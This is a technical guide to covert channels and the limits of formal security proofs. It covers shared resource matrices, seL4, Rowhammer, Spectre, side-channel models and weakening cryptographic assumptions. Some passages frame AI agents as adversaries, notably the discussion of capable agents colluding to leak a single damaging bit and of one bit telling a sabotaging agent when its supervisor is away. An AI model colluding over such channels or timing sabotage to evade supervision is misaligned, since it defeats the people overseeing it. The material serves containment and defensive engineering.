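High is a process that holds secrets, and Low is a process that must not learn them. Suppose the disk has room for one file, and the input sequence w is "High creates a file, Low creates a file". Low gets an error. If we delete High's input, Low's request succeeds. Low's output changes, so High interferes with Low, and anyone trying to prove noninterference for this model would discover the channel.

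That works only if the model includes the quota. A specification can easily describe files without limiting how many there are. In that model, Low's request succeeds whether or not High has created anything, so noninterference is provable, but the real disk still fills up. Similarly, if the model's outputs include the answer to each request but not the time it took, the theorem cannot exclude any timing channel.

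Checking every sequence of inputs is impractical, so Goguen and Meseguer also proved an "unwinding theorem" that reduces the work to single steps. The engineer labels each variable in the model as visible or invisible to Low and then proves three things:

- High's inputs never change a visible variable.
- The outputs Low receives depend only on visible variables.
- No step lets an invisible variable affect a visible one.

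A variable that is missing from the model has no label, so none of these proofs covers it.

### The shared resource matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) introduced a systematic way to search for channels that works on an English description, a formal specification or program code.

1. Make a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's size or whether it is locked, and a column for each operation.
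2. Write R in a cell if the operation can read the attribute, and M if it can modify it. An operation reads an attribute if the attribute's value affects what the operation does, even if the user never sees the value.
3. Add indirect reads. If one operation reads an attribute that a second operation modifies, the first also indirectly reads everything the second reads. Repeat until there is nothing to add.
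4. For each row with both an R and an M, check whether High can cause the change and Low can detect it.

Kemmerer's example of an indirect read is a login operation that reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Any operation that reads the list might reveal something about the passwords without opening the password file.

The matrix below describes a machine where High and Low have separate folders but share a disk quota. Low cannot read High's files. The operation `read` returns a file's contents. `create` stores a new file if there is room and otherwise returns an error. `delete` removes one of the process's own files and frees its space. `status` shows whether a low-space warning is on, and `create` and `delete` update that warning. Brackets mark the indirect reads from step 3.

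| Attribute | `read` | `create` | `delete` | `status` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | R | M | M | |
| Free space in the quota | (R) | R, M | R, M | (R) |
| Low-space warning | | M | M | R |

The indirect read under `status` is there because `create` checks the free space before setting the warning. The one under `read` is there because a file has contents only if `create` found room for it.

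All three rows contain both an R and an M, so each needs checking:

- **File contents.** High can change only its own files, and Low cannot read them. This row gives High no way to signal to Low.
- **Free space.** High changes it by creating and deleting files, and Low detects the change when `create` returns an error. This is Millen's channel. Hiding the error would not close it, because Low could try to read the file it had just asked for and see whether it existed. `delete` also uses the free space, but Low learns nothing from it because deleting its own file always succeeds.
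- **Low-space warning.** High can switch the warning on by filling the disk, and Low can see it through `status`.

Kemmerer dismisses a path if the policy already allows the communication, if the receiver learns nothing useful, or if the sender and receiver are the same process. Any other path is a potential channel, and the engineer must then work out whether the sender and receiver could coordinate well enough to use it.

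Giving High and Low separate quotas and separate warnings would close both channels in the example, but neither process could then use the other's spare space. The same channel can appear between two AI agents that share a limit on calls to an online service, since one agent can use up the limit and the other then gets an error.

The matrix can miss channels if its rows or columns are incomplete, and Kemmerer doesn't claim it finds every channel. In his example, the system keeps a set of the processes reading each file. The English description puts no limit on the size of this set, but a real implementation has to, and a process could then signal by filling the set up.

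Gligor describes how analysts of Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX, built a matrix for three internal variables from the system's manuals and then analysed the source code with an automated tool. The matrix had missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. An engineer who has the code should therefore build the matrix from it, although this can take a lot of work. Analysing the Secure Xenix code by hand, with a different method, took two programmer-years.

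When a specification leaves an outcome open, Kemmerer assumes that the operation may read every attribute. This is the same precaution as the "anything else" action in the earlier toy example, and it also produces false alarms that someone has to investigate.

The matrix can also help find timing channels, although UT Austin's lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels* restrict it to storage channels. Kemmerer added a row for the system clock and an operation that lets a process give up the processor early. He then found that one process could signal to another by varying how long it kept the processor.

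Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the matrix to the design of a secure Honeywell computer. Gligor considers noninterference better for showing that trusted processes are isolated than for analysing kernels, which have many shared variables.

### The exclusive monitor in seL4

The 2012 information-flow proof for seL4 used a variant of noninterference. The kernel divides the machine into partitions, which are compartments for programs that may communicate only where the policy allows it. This property requires that if two machine states differ only in information a given partition is not allowed to receive, and the machine runs for the same number of steps from each, that partition ends up with the same contents both times.

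The proof uncovered several channels. One existed because seL4 deletes an object once the last reference to it is gone, which could let one partition detect whether another still held a reference. To prevent this, the team required the operator to store an extra copy of each such reference where no partition can delete it.

The kernel's specification also left some choices open, and the real kernel, like the machine in the earlier example, might make them based on a secret. The proof therefore failed wherever a program could see the result of an open choice. According to *seL4*, the team spent about 23 person-months making the specification more exact.

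This check works only for stored values that the kernel uses, because their effects appear in the specification as open choices. The team had warned about values that the kernel never reads, and Anna Lyons soon found one that the kernel failed to clear.

The channel the model left out was the exclusive monitor, a piece of processor state that helps programs update shared memory safely. The LDREX instruction loads a value and sets a mark in the monitor. The STREX instruction stores a value only if the mark is still set, and returns whether the store succeeded. Because seL4 did not clear the mark when it switched partitions, one program could set it or leave it unset, and the next could run STREX to detect whether it was set.

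A shared resource matrix whose columns list only kernel operations would have missed this channel too, because programs run LDREX and STREX without calling the kernel. Gligor recommends including the processor's instructions and user-visible registers in the analysis. In a matrix that included them, the exclusive monitor would have a row with an M under LDREX and an R under STREX.

Within months, work began on another proof to find out whether seL4 failed to clear anything else. It used a fuller model of the ARM processor, which Fox and Myreen had tested extensively against real chips. Murray and van Oorschot describe this proof as a way of exploring the processor's state. An engineer might have found any remaining state by reading the model, but having to prove confidentiality made it less likely that the team had overlooked something. The team completed the proof and connected it to the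 kernel model, but had not published it by 2018.

A more detailed model still includes only what the people who build it know about. In a mailing-list exchange with his colleague Gernot Heiser (2021), Gerwin Klein called such a model the standard formal answer to hidden state, but said it isn't feasible when the manufacturer hasn't documented the hardware. Researchers can search for undocumented features, but they can't know when they have found them all. The seL4 project has since completed a confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, which also depends on the project's published assumptions about the hardware.

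### How quickly a secret can leak

Some channels are too expensive to close. Lampson's cheaper alternative was to limit their capacity, which is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information without errors. If N(t) is the number of different messages that a sender can transmit in t seconds, the capacity is the limit of

log₂ N(t) / t

as t grows. For example, a sender who can fill a disk or leave room on it once per second has 2ᵗ possible messages in t seconds, which gives a capacity of 1 bit per second.

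Gligor calculates the capacity of two channels in Secure Xenix from measured times. In the faster one, the sender either fills a system table of files or leaves room in it. In the slower one, the receiver tries to delete a directory, which fails if the sender has put a file in it. The table shows how long a 256-bit encryption key would take to leak at these and other rates.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
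|---|---|---|
| Secure Xenix file table | 47.6 | about 5 seconds |
| Illustrative rate | 1 | 256 seconds |
| Secure Xenix directory deletion | 0.512 | 500 seconds |
| Illustrative rate | 0.01 | 25,600 seconds, or about 7 hours |

A program that leaks 0.01 bits per second could reveal a whole 256-bit key overnight. Keeping the total below 256 bits for a year would require a rate of less than one bit every 34 hours. Even that would be too fast, because an attacker who had 200 bits of the key could find the other 56 by trying every combination.

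Rules about acceptable leak rates can mislead. Millen recalls that US government guidance treated 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. That speed is unrelated to the size of a key, and the risk to a key depends on the total number of bits that can leak before someone replaces it or shuts down the program.

Adding random noise to a channel lowers its capacity but doesn't usually bring it to zero. Lampson noted that a sender with very little effect on the rest of the system can still get a message through reliably by using error-correcting codes.

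### Whether a low leak rate means low harm

Noninterference forbids leaking even a fraction of a bit. Millen told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that people really want to know whether someone can set up a recurrent channel that yields a large amount of information. Focusing on large leaks is reasonable for a 256-bit key, since one leaked bit is almost useless.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information leaks need not limit the harm when the sender and receiver are capable AI agents. Suppose Lampson's service and its owner are both such agents, and the service has access to a customer's medical or financial records. Because both agents know a lot about the world, they may recognise, without discussing it, which fact about the customer would be most damaging, such as a particular diagnosis. The service then has to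 send only whether the customer has that diagnosis, which takes one bit. An agent can also use one bit to tell another agent which of two harmful actions to take.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that this can be described as data compression, with the agents' shared knowledge serving as a codebook, but argues that the danger lies in which information the agents choose to keep.

Selective leaks were possible before AI agents. Schroeder de Witt says that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer leaking a credit score to leaking some arbitrary part of a record, but the owner of Lampson's service may have written it to steal data and could have programmed it to send the most damaging bit. With AI agents, nobody has to choose that bit or agree on a code in advance. The note gives theoretical reasons to expect this but reports no experiment of its own on how reliably agents can do it.

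There is also a limit on how much a few bits can help. Suppose the sender can transmit k bits in total, so that there are 2ᵏ possible messages. A receiver with no channel could choose one of these messages at random and act as if it had arrived. It would choose the right one with probability 1/2ᵏ. As long as a wrong guess doesn't undo any harm, this gives

expected harm with k bits ≤ 2ᵏ × greatest expected harm with no channel

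One bit can therefore at most double the expected harm a determined receiver could already do by guessing. It raises the chance of guessing a random 256-bit key from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to 1 in 2²⁵⁵, which makes no practical difference. But if the receiver has to choose between two equally likely targets, one bit raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%.

This limit is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, the factor grows quickly, and a channel of 0.01 bits per second carries ten bits in 17 minutes, which allows a factor of 1,024. Second, the limit is relative to a receiver that guesses when it has no information. An agent that could sabotage a system while its supervisor is away, but would be shut down if caught, might do nothing without information about the supervisor. A single bit from another agent could tell it when to act, and the actual harm would go from none to all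 the damage it can do. Schroeder de Witt's warning is therefore most serious for systems whose safety depends on an agent being too uncertain to take a risk.

He gives three conditions, any one of which would make low leakage imply low harm: the sender is not strategic, the agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to carry that fact. The first two are hard to establish for a capable AI system. The third can be measured, and limiting capacity often achieves it when the harm depends on leaking many bits, as with a long document. For a yes-or-no fact, though, the total leak has to stay below one bit, and a channel of 0.01 bits per second leaks one bit in 100 seconds.

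An engineer who finds a channel in the matrix should record its rate, how long it will be available, and the worst thing a receiver could do with one bit. If one bit could do unacceptable harm, slowing the channel down won't be enough. The engineer has to close it or take away the receiver's ability to do that harm.

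## Check the hardware and physics beneath the model

Most proofs about software treat the machine as an instruction set, which lists the commands a processor accepts and how each one changes its registers and memory. Real processors also have caches, predictors and leaking electrical charges. A proof about a program doesn't account for anything the machine model leaves out, as seL4's developers found with the exclusive monitor. The assumptions that fail at this level often go unwritten because they seem so ordinary.

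### Rowhammer and the rules of memory

Formal models usually represent memory as a table from addresses to values. Write m for the table before a step and m′ for the table afterwards. Two rules then describe memory:

- Reading an address changes nothing, so m′(b) = m(b) for every address b.
- Writing v to address a changes only that address, so m′(a) = v, and m′(b) = m(b) for every other b.

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated that real chips can break both rules. DRAM, the main memory of nearly all computers, stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read or write any part of it. Because the charge leaks, the computer refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. Opening one row repeatedly makes some capacitors in nearby rows leak faster. If they lose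 too much charge before the next refresh, their bits flip, even though no program has written to them.

Rowhammer attacks repeatedly access one row of memory to flip bits in nearby rows. Kim and colleagues caused such flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every one made in 2012 or 2013, and 139,000 accesses were sometimes enough. Since nearby rows can belong to different programs, a program can corrupt another program's data just by reading its own. A proof that an operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory relies on the premise that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, which is false on these modules.

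An obvious repair is to add three things to the model, each of which has turned out to be difficult: the physical position of each row, a count of how often the chip has opened it since the last refresh, and a threshold count above which any bit in the neighbouring rows can change. The engineer could then prove isolation for a machine that refreshes the neighbouring rows in time.

Manufacturers don't publish the threshold, and it changes over time. In *DiscoRD*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) measured 317,985 rows in 212 chips, 1,000 times each. The lowest threshold shifted by at least 21%, and the row with the lowest threshold in one measurement could rank 213th in another. Counting how often a row is opened isn't sufficient either, because keeping it open for a long time also flips bits, even with few openings. The affected rows need not be neighbours. In *ColumnDisturb*, Yüksel,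 Olgun and colleagues (2025) showed that opening one row can disturb cells in as many as 3,072 rows, through the wires that connect cells in the same column. This usually takes longer than the normal refresh interval, but in one module it took only 63.6 milliseconds. A proof of isolation based on the repaired model would therefore have relied on another false premise.

Simulators have a similar problem. *HammerSim* (2026) uses several probability distributions for bit flips, because models that treat all memory alike don't match the variation between real modules.

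A model in which any bit can flip at any time would cover all these effects, but an engineer could prove almost nothing with it, because the program is in the same memory and its bits could flip too. A more useful model limits the number of flips. For example, some memory has an error-correcting code that can repair one wrong bit in each group of 136. The premise is then that no group ever has two wrong bits at once. This will sometimes be false, but engineers can estimate how often. Olgun and colleagues predict that, with the code alone, the worst module they tested would have an uncorrectable error about every 14,200 hours (19 months). If the computer also checks and repairs its memory every 65 hours or so, and gives rows more protection once bits in them have flipped, the predicted time between errors rises to 18.4 million hours, or about 2,100 years. An operator with 10,000 modules that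 bad, all under constant attack, should still expect an error about every 11 weeks.

### Spectre and the trace of a wrong guess

A cache is a small, fast store for recently used data. It has numbered sets, and the address of a piece of data determines which set it goes into. Murray and van Oorschot discuss this fragment of C code:

```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) {
    r = a[i];
}
```

The code reads item `i` of the array `a` only if `i` is within the array. An engineer could model the code and the cache and prove that running the code can change only the cache sets that `i`, `r` and the array can occupy. When `i` is too large, the model skips the read, so nothing from outside the array enters the cache.

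Many real processors predict the result of the comparison before it finishes, carry on, and undo their work if the prediction was wrong. This is called speculative execution. Suppose the array has 16 items and i is 1,000. The processor may predict that i is in range, load whatever is stored at `a[1000]`, then detect the error and restore `r`. According to the instruction set, the read never happened, but the data is still in the cache. The Spectre attacks, published in January 2018, use traces like this to learn secrets. The false premise is that code which never officially executes leaves no trace in the cache.

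A better model would include the cache and let the processor follow the wrong side of a branch for a limited number of steps. It would then undo the changes to registers and memory but not to the cache. With this model, an attempt to prove the claim fails, as it should. Murray and van Oorschot warn that engineers may need to add some other exotic processor feature to the model the following year.

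CleanupSpec is a processor design that undoes cache changes after the processor guesses wrong. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (Li, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack, unXpec, that measures how long this clean-up takes. In one example, the time differed by 32 processor cycles depending on whether a secret bit was 0 or 1. A model that includes the cache but not timing would miss this leak.

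### What the ARM manual leaves open

Sometimes the manufacturer's description leaves behaviour unspecified. Besides the "UNKNOWN" values discussed earlier, the ARM manual describes some instructions as "UNPREDICTABLE" in certain conditions, so chip designers can choose what happens. Murray and van Oorschot found that the model behind Khakpour and colleagues' isolation proofs treats this much like an error, after which it specifies no behaviour. A real chip will still do something, and a malicious program can run such an instruction on purpose.

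The proofs therefore depend on an informal rule in the manual that UNPREDICTABLE behaviour must not do anything a program couldn't do with predictable instructions at the same or a lower level of privilege. The manual is somewhat unclear about whether this rule excludes leaks, but Murray and van Oorschot think it was meant to and that the model is reasonable for its purpose. The proofs still assume that the chip's designers followed the rule, so this is a premise to list.

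They suggest that a nondeterministic model, which allows several outcomes, might have been more accurate. For a proof that one program can't alter another's memory, the model could allow every outcome within the program's privileges. For a secrecy proof, the choice of outcome must also depend only on information the program could already access.

### The evolved radio

Researchers found Rowhammer and Spectre by studying how machines work. A blind search can also find effects that a model leaves out. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes experiments in which a program designed circuits by trial and error on a board with ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches. The program set the switches, measured the circuit's output and scored it, then made new circuits by combining and varying the best ones.

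The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use capacitors to set the rate, but the board had none. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over 2 milliseconds, and k is a constant. The second term rewards a steady frequency near the target. At 60 hertz or below, the score was just a, so that the hum of the mains supply would not count as oscillation. Layzell rewarded strength, even for noise, because in earlier trials the search had never got started without it.

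Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and unsteady. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady long enough to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because it gave them a path to ground.

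Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced the radio. The programmer of a simulation has to decide in advance which effects of the surroundings on each component to include, and has to leave out most of them to keep the computation manageable. If the simulated laboratory has no radio waves, no circuit can pick them up. A simulation of one of the oscillators didn't oscillate at all, even with all the stray capacitance that the researchers expected. A model can include an effect once somebody knows about it, and when the researchers represented the oscilloscope as a resistor in another simulation, that circuit did work.

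*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opens its discussion of reliable agents with the radio. Soares and Fallenstein warn that intelligent search in the real world can find shortcuts that a simplified model doesn't account for, and that a much more capable system might find far stranger ones. They conclude that testing is not enough, and that people also need a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. That is reasonable, but the radio is just as much of a problem for formal arguments, because a proof about the virtual circuit board would also have left out the radio waves.

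The experiment is good evidence that optimisation can exploit an unmodelled channel without any intention. The search only tried circuits on real hardware and kept the ones that scored well. Training an AI system on real machines could reward the use of an unmodelled channel in the same way.

This experiment doesn't show whether an AI system could exploit radio deliberately. The circuits had no goals and no knowledge of the laboratory, and the search found the radio signals only because they immediately affected the score. An AI system trained in a simulation without radio waves would get no such feedback. To use radio deliberately, it would have to know or work out that the channel existed and then plan around it. Finding out how well AI systems can do that requires experiments on AI systems. The scoring rule was also partly responsible for the result. A score that gave no credit for amplified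 noise might have prevented the radios without anyone modelling radio waves.

### Model what an attacker can observe

Nemati, Buiras and colleagues (2020) say in *Validation of Abstract Side-Channel Models for Computer Architectures* that modeling every side channel of a modern processor is infeasible, partly because manufacturers keep some of the details secret. An observational model is a more practical alternative that leaves out the physics and specifies what an attacker might learn from each step. A step from state s to state s′ is written s —o→ s′, where o is the observation, which may be empty.

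On a very simple processor with no cache, a program's running time depends only on which instructions it executes. The engineer can therefore leave the clock out of the model and assume that the attacker sees every instruction executed. This assumption is cautious because it usually gives the attacker more information than a real one would have. The model would still be wrong for a processor that takes longer to multiply some numbers than others.

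An argument for secrecy then has two parts:

1. The program produces the same observations whatever the secret is. An engineer can prove this.
2. If two starting states produce the same observations in the model, an attacker can't tell them apart on the real processor. This is called soundness, and it is a claim about the hardware.

Nemati and colleagues built Scam-V, a tool that looks for counterexamples to the second part. It generates a short program and finds pairs of starting states that should look the same to the attacker. It then runs the program from both states in a pair on a real processor and compares what ends up in the cache. If the attacker could see a difference, the model is unsound.

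They tested the processor of a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer. The processor doesn't use speculative execution, so the failures they found are unrelated to Spectre. Its data cache has 128 sets, each with room for four blocks of 64 bytes. They ran each experiment ten times and excluded any with inconsistent results.

| What the attacker sees in the model | Test programs | Experiments | Counterexamples |
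|---|---|---|---|
| The cache set of each access | Sequences of loads | 39,660 | 19 |
| The cache set of each access | Random | 20,872 | 18 |
| Only accesses to sets 61–127 | Evenly spaced loads | 36,160 | 3,460 |
| Only accesses to sets 64–127 | Evenly spaced loads | 37,843 | 0 |
| The cache set and memory block of each access | Random | 20,256 | 0 |
| The cache set and memory block of each access | Sequences of loads | 23,120 | 5 |
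| The cache set and memory block of each access | Loads aimed at early eviction | 23,290 | 16 |

Nemati and colleagues expected the model in the first two rows to fail, and used it to check that the tool worked. The next two rows test a common defence that reserves part of the cache for the program with the secret. The processor has a prefetcher, which detects evenly spaced loads and fetches the next block before the program loads it. When the reserved part ended just before set 61, the prefetcher sometimes fetched past the boundary and left a trace where the attacker could see it. When the boundary was at set 64, it lined up with the computer's 4,096-byte memory pages, and the experiments found no counterexamples, though 6,967 of them were inconclusive. Nemati and colleagues conjecture that the prefetcher stops at page boundaries.

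They had expected the model in the last three rows to be sound. Random programs produced no evidence against it in 20,000 tests, but more targeted programs did. In some cases the processor removed data from a cache set that still had room, depending on the time between loads. This behaviour is undocumented. In others, the result depended on where in a 64-byte block the data was, which none of their models let the attacker observe.

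The tool also found ordinary mistakes, including one in a widely used formal model of ARM's version 8 instruction set. The CBNZ instruction should jump if a value is not zero, but in the model it jumped if the value was zero. With an error like that, even a proof that a program calculates the right answer may not apply to the real chip.

These tests assume an attacker who can see what is in the cache without noise. A counterexample therefore shows that a model is unsound, but not that an attack would be practical. These are the right tests for a guarantee that is supposed to hold in the worst case.

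### Measure leaks and test for constant time

If an engineer can't rule out a leak, she can measure how often a known attack succeeds. In statistical model checking, she runs the real system or a detailed simulation many times and calculates bounds on the probability of some outcome. Li and colleagues apply this to side channels. If an attack fails in all of N independent runs, the confidence that its probability of success is below F is

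1 − (1 − F)ᴺ

If an attack fails about 300 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 consecutive failures.

In one case study, an attacker tries to work out an encryption key from the victim's use of the cache, and the victim changes the key after 2,500 messages. Other activity on the computer adds noise, which makes the key harder to work out. Running 100 simulated attacks at each noise level gave a 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate of 83% to 96% with little noise, and 3% to 15% with a lot.

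Making every clean-up take the same time closes the unXpec channel but slows programs down by 22% to 73%, so they also tested a defence that hides the timing difference only half the time. This halves the slowdown, but the attacker still typically gets about 70% of the bits of a 1,000-bit secret right, compared with 50% by guessing. Without this measurement, a designer could easily mistake random delays for a solution.

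As Li and colleagues say, their method needs no simplified model of the processor. But they ran their case studies on a simulator, which is itself a model, and they had to program the noise. The simulator would not show an undocumented effect like early eviction unless somebody had built it in. The method also covers only known attacks by an attacker with a fixed strategy, so a low measured success rate is not evidence about an attack that nobody has thought of.

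Code can calculate the right answer for every input and still leak information about a secret key by taking longer with some keys than with others. Programmers of cryptographic software try to prevent this by writing constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on secrets. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for verification. The prover accepted 49,280 proof obligations, but none of them covers timing.

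Philipp therefore used two testing tools. TIMECOP looks for branches and memory addresses that depend on secret data, and dudect times the code on different inputs and checks whether the timings differ statistically. If the code failed, the agents had to fix it. Philipp describes constant time as "validated", never as "proven", and lists side channels among the things the project takes on trust. The results include this check for AES encryption and several other algorithms, but not for the project's post-quantum signature schemes or network protocols.

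Code can also be proved constant-time, and Nemati and colleagues mention tools that do this using observational models. Such a proof is only as reliable as its model of what the attacker sees, whereas a timing test runs on the real processor. An engineer who needs constant-time code should do both, and test the final machine code, because Philipp's proofs concern the source code and the compiler is unverified.

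### Decide how deep to model

A more detailed model takes more work to build and check, and some of the details are secret. The engineer should therefore start from the property and the adversary, and include only the layers through which the adversary could affect the property.

| Property | Adversary | What the model needs | A premise to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program gives correct results | None, only accidental faults | Instruction set and memory errors | Error correction repairs almost every flipped bit |
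| No program alters another's memory | Runs programs on the same machine | Also memory protection, devices that write to memory, and Rowhammer | The defence covers every pattern of access |
| A program keeps its secrets | Sees only its replies, over a network | Instruction set, and the content and timing of replies | Response time doesn't depend on secrets |
| A program keeps its secrets | Runs programs on the same processor | Also caches, prefetching and speculative execution | The observational model is sound for this chip |
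| A program keeps its secrets | Has measuring equipment near the machine | Also power use and radio emissions | Shielding works at the relevant frequencies |

How detailed the hardware model must be depends heavily on the AI agent's tools. An agent that can only request files from a list has little control over how the processor uses its memory and cache. An agent with a shell can write and run its own programs, so the engineer has to treat it like any other adversary running code on the same machine. Giving an agent a shell can therefore make a previously adequate hardware model too simple, even if the hardware stays the same.

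The engineer can stop adding layers when no lower layer could let this adversary violate the property. If she can't establish that, she can state an assumption about the next layer and measure how well it holds. It is often easier to change the machine than to extend the model all the way down to physics, as some researchers hope to do. For example, if the secret and the agent are on separate computers, those computers share no cache or memory, and the engineer can concentrate on the network between them.

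She should check the layers again after changing the system to make a proof work. seL4's developers introduced a new scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, to prove the absence of storage channels. Murray and van Oorschot report that the developers noted this scheduler might itself introduce timing channels, which the proof doesn't cover. She should also check after changing the processor, because an observational model that passes every test on one chip may be unsound on another.

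## Check what an adversary is assumed unable to do

Even a perfect model of the hardware doesn't establish what an attacker can work out. Suppose a gateway accepts a command only if it carries a valid digital signature. A proof that an AI agent can't issue its own commands then depends on the assumption that the agent can't forge a signature. Cryptographers have decades of experience with such assumptions about what an attacker can achieve, and several of theirs failed or weakened in 2026.

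### Security proofs as reductions

In a digital signature scheme, a signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Cryptographers cannot prove that forgery is impossible, because an attacker could in principle try every secret key. Instead, they prove by reduction that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem assumed to be hard.

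The proof describes an algorithm B that uses the attacker A as a component. B takes an instance of the hard problem, disguises it as a public key and gives it to A. If A asks for signatures on other messages, B produces convincing ones. When A forges a signature, B turns the forgery into a solution. This typically gives an inequality of the form

P(A forges a signature) ≤ L × P(B solves the problem) + δ

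- A is any attacker that takes at most a stated number of steps. B takes slightly more.
- L is the loss. It is 1 if B can use every forgery, and larger if B can use only some of them.
- δ is the small chance that A succeeds by luck, without helping B.

The inequality is a theorem, but it gives a guarantee only if we also assume that no algorithm as fast as B solves the problem with more than some tiny probability.

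A scheme has a strength of k bits if the best known attack takes about 2ᵏ steps. Cutting the strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work by a factor of 2⁶⁴. A cluster that tries a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try 2¹²⁸ keys, but only 213 days to try 2⁶⁴.

Suppose that t steps solve the hard problem with probability t/2ᵏ, that L is 2¹⁰, and that δ is negligible. An attacker who takes 2⁶⁰ steps, which is 13 days on that cluster, forges a signature with probability at most

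- 2¹⁰ × 2⁶⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁸ if k is 128;
- 2¹⁰ × 2⁶⁰/2⁶⁴ = 64 if k is 64.

The reduction is still valid, but the second bound guarantees nothing against this attacker, because a probability is never more than 1.

Nobody has proved that the problems behind today's public-key schemes are hard. People think they are hard because attempts to solve them have failed. Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) argues that too few people have worked on these problems, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

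### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. It used a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and hid the lattice's simple structure behind a transformation. Its security depended on the assumption that nobody could efficiently undo that transformation.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice could do it much faster, which would halve the number of security bits. They didn't know of such a symmetry, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found one.

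The model worked with one researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on project management. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that anyone who can find shortest vectors in a lattice of about half the expected dimension can recover a HAWK key, so breaking HAWK is no harder than solving that easier problem. The attack is a reduction in the opposite direction from a security proof, which shows that a scheme is at least as hard to break as some problem.

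| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | a factor of 2²⁶, or 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | a factor of 2⁴², or 4.4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | a factor of 2¹⁰⁶ |

Anthropic describes this as cutting key strength in half, but by these estimates the two full-size versions lost 28% and 37% of their bits. Both are still impractical to attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), recovering a HAWK-256 key takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement because the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would have made it uncompetitive.

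A human could also have found this attack. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks came very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The attack is evidence that AI can quickly and cheaply finish work that experts have started. An assumption that is safe only because nobody has had time to follow up a published idea is therefore much weaker than it used to be.

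### Factoring records and forgery without factoring

RSA, a public-key scheme from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers, which means recovering the primes from the product. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number using 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). That was the public record for RSA challenge numbers until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit one.

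Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the cost of factoring RSA-260 at $414,000, for about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time. Lu used a known algorithm, and AI coding agents helped adapt the software to graphics chips and tune it. He estimates that this made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper than the previous public state of the art. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026) reports that Steve Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number later that month, with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips.

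Neither result threatens the 2,048-bit keys in normal use. But they show that an attack can become much easier without any new mathematics, so an engineer who watches only for better algorithms will miss part of the risk.

Some predictions about RSA have held up. Shamir and Tromer recall in *Factoring Large Numbers with the TWIRL Device* that around 1999 people believed 1,024-bit keys would be safe for the next 15 to 20 years. After 27 years, nobody has publicly announced factoring one.

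However, an attacker may not need to factor an RSA key to forge its signatures. Factoring the key is enough, and cryptographers generally assumed it was also necessary. In September 2026, researchers in San Diego and Nancy forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key without factoring it. The Russian magazine Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that this took 1,380 core-years, compared with an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 for factoring the key. The researchers wrote their code without AI. For 2,048-bit keys, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the attack reduces the work from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰.

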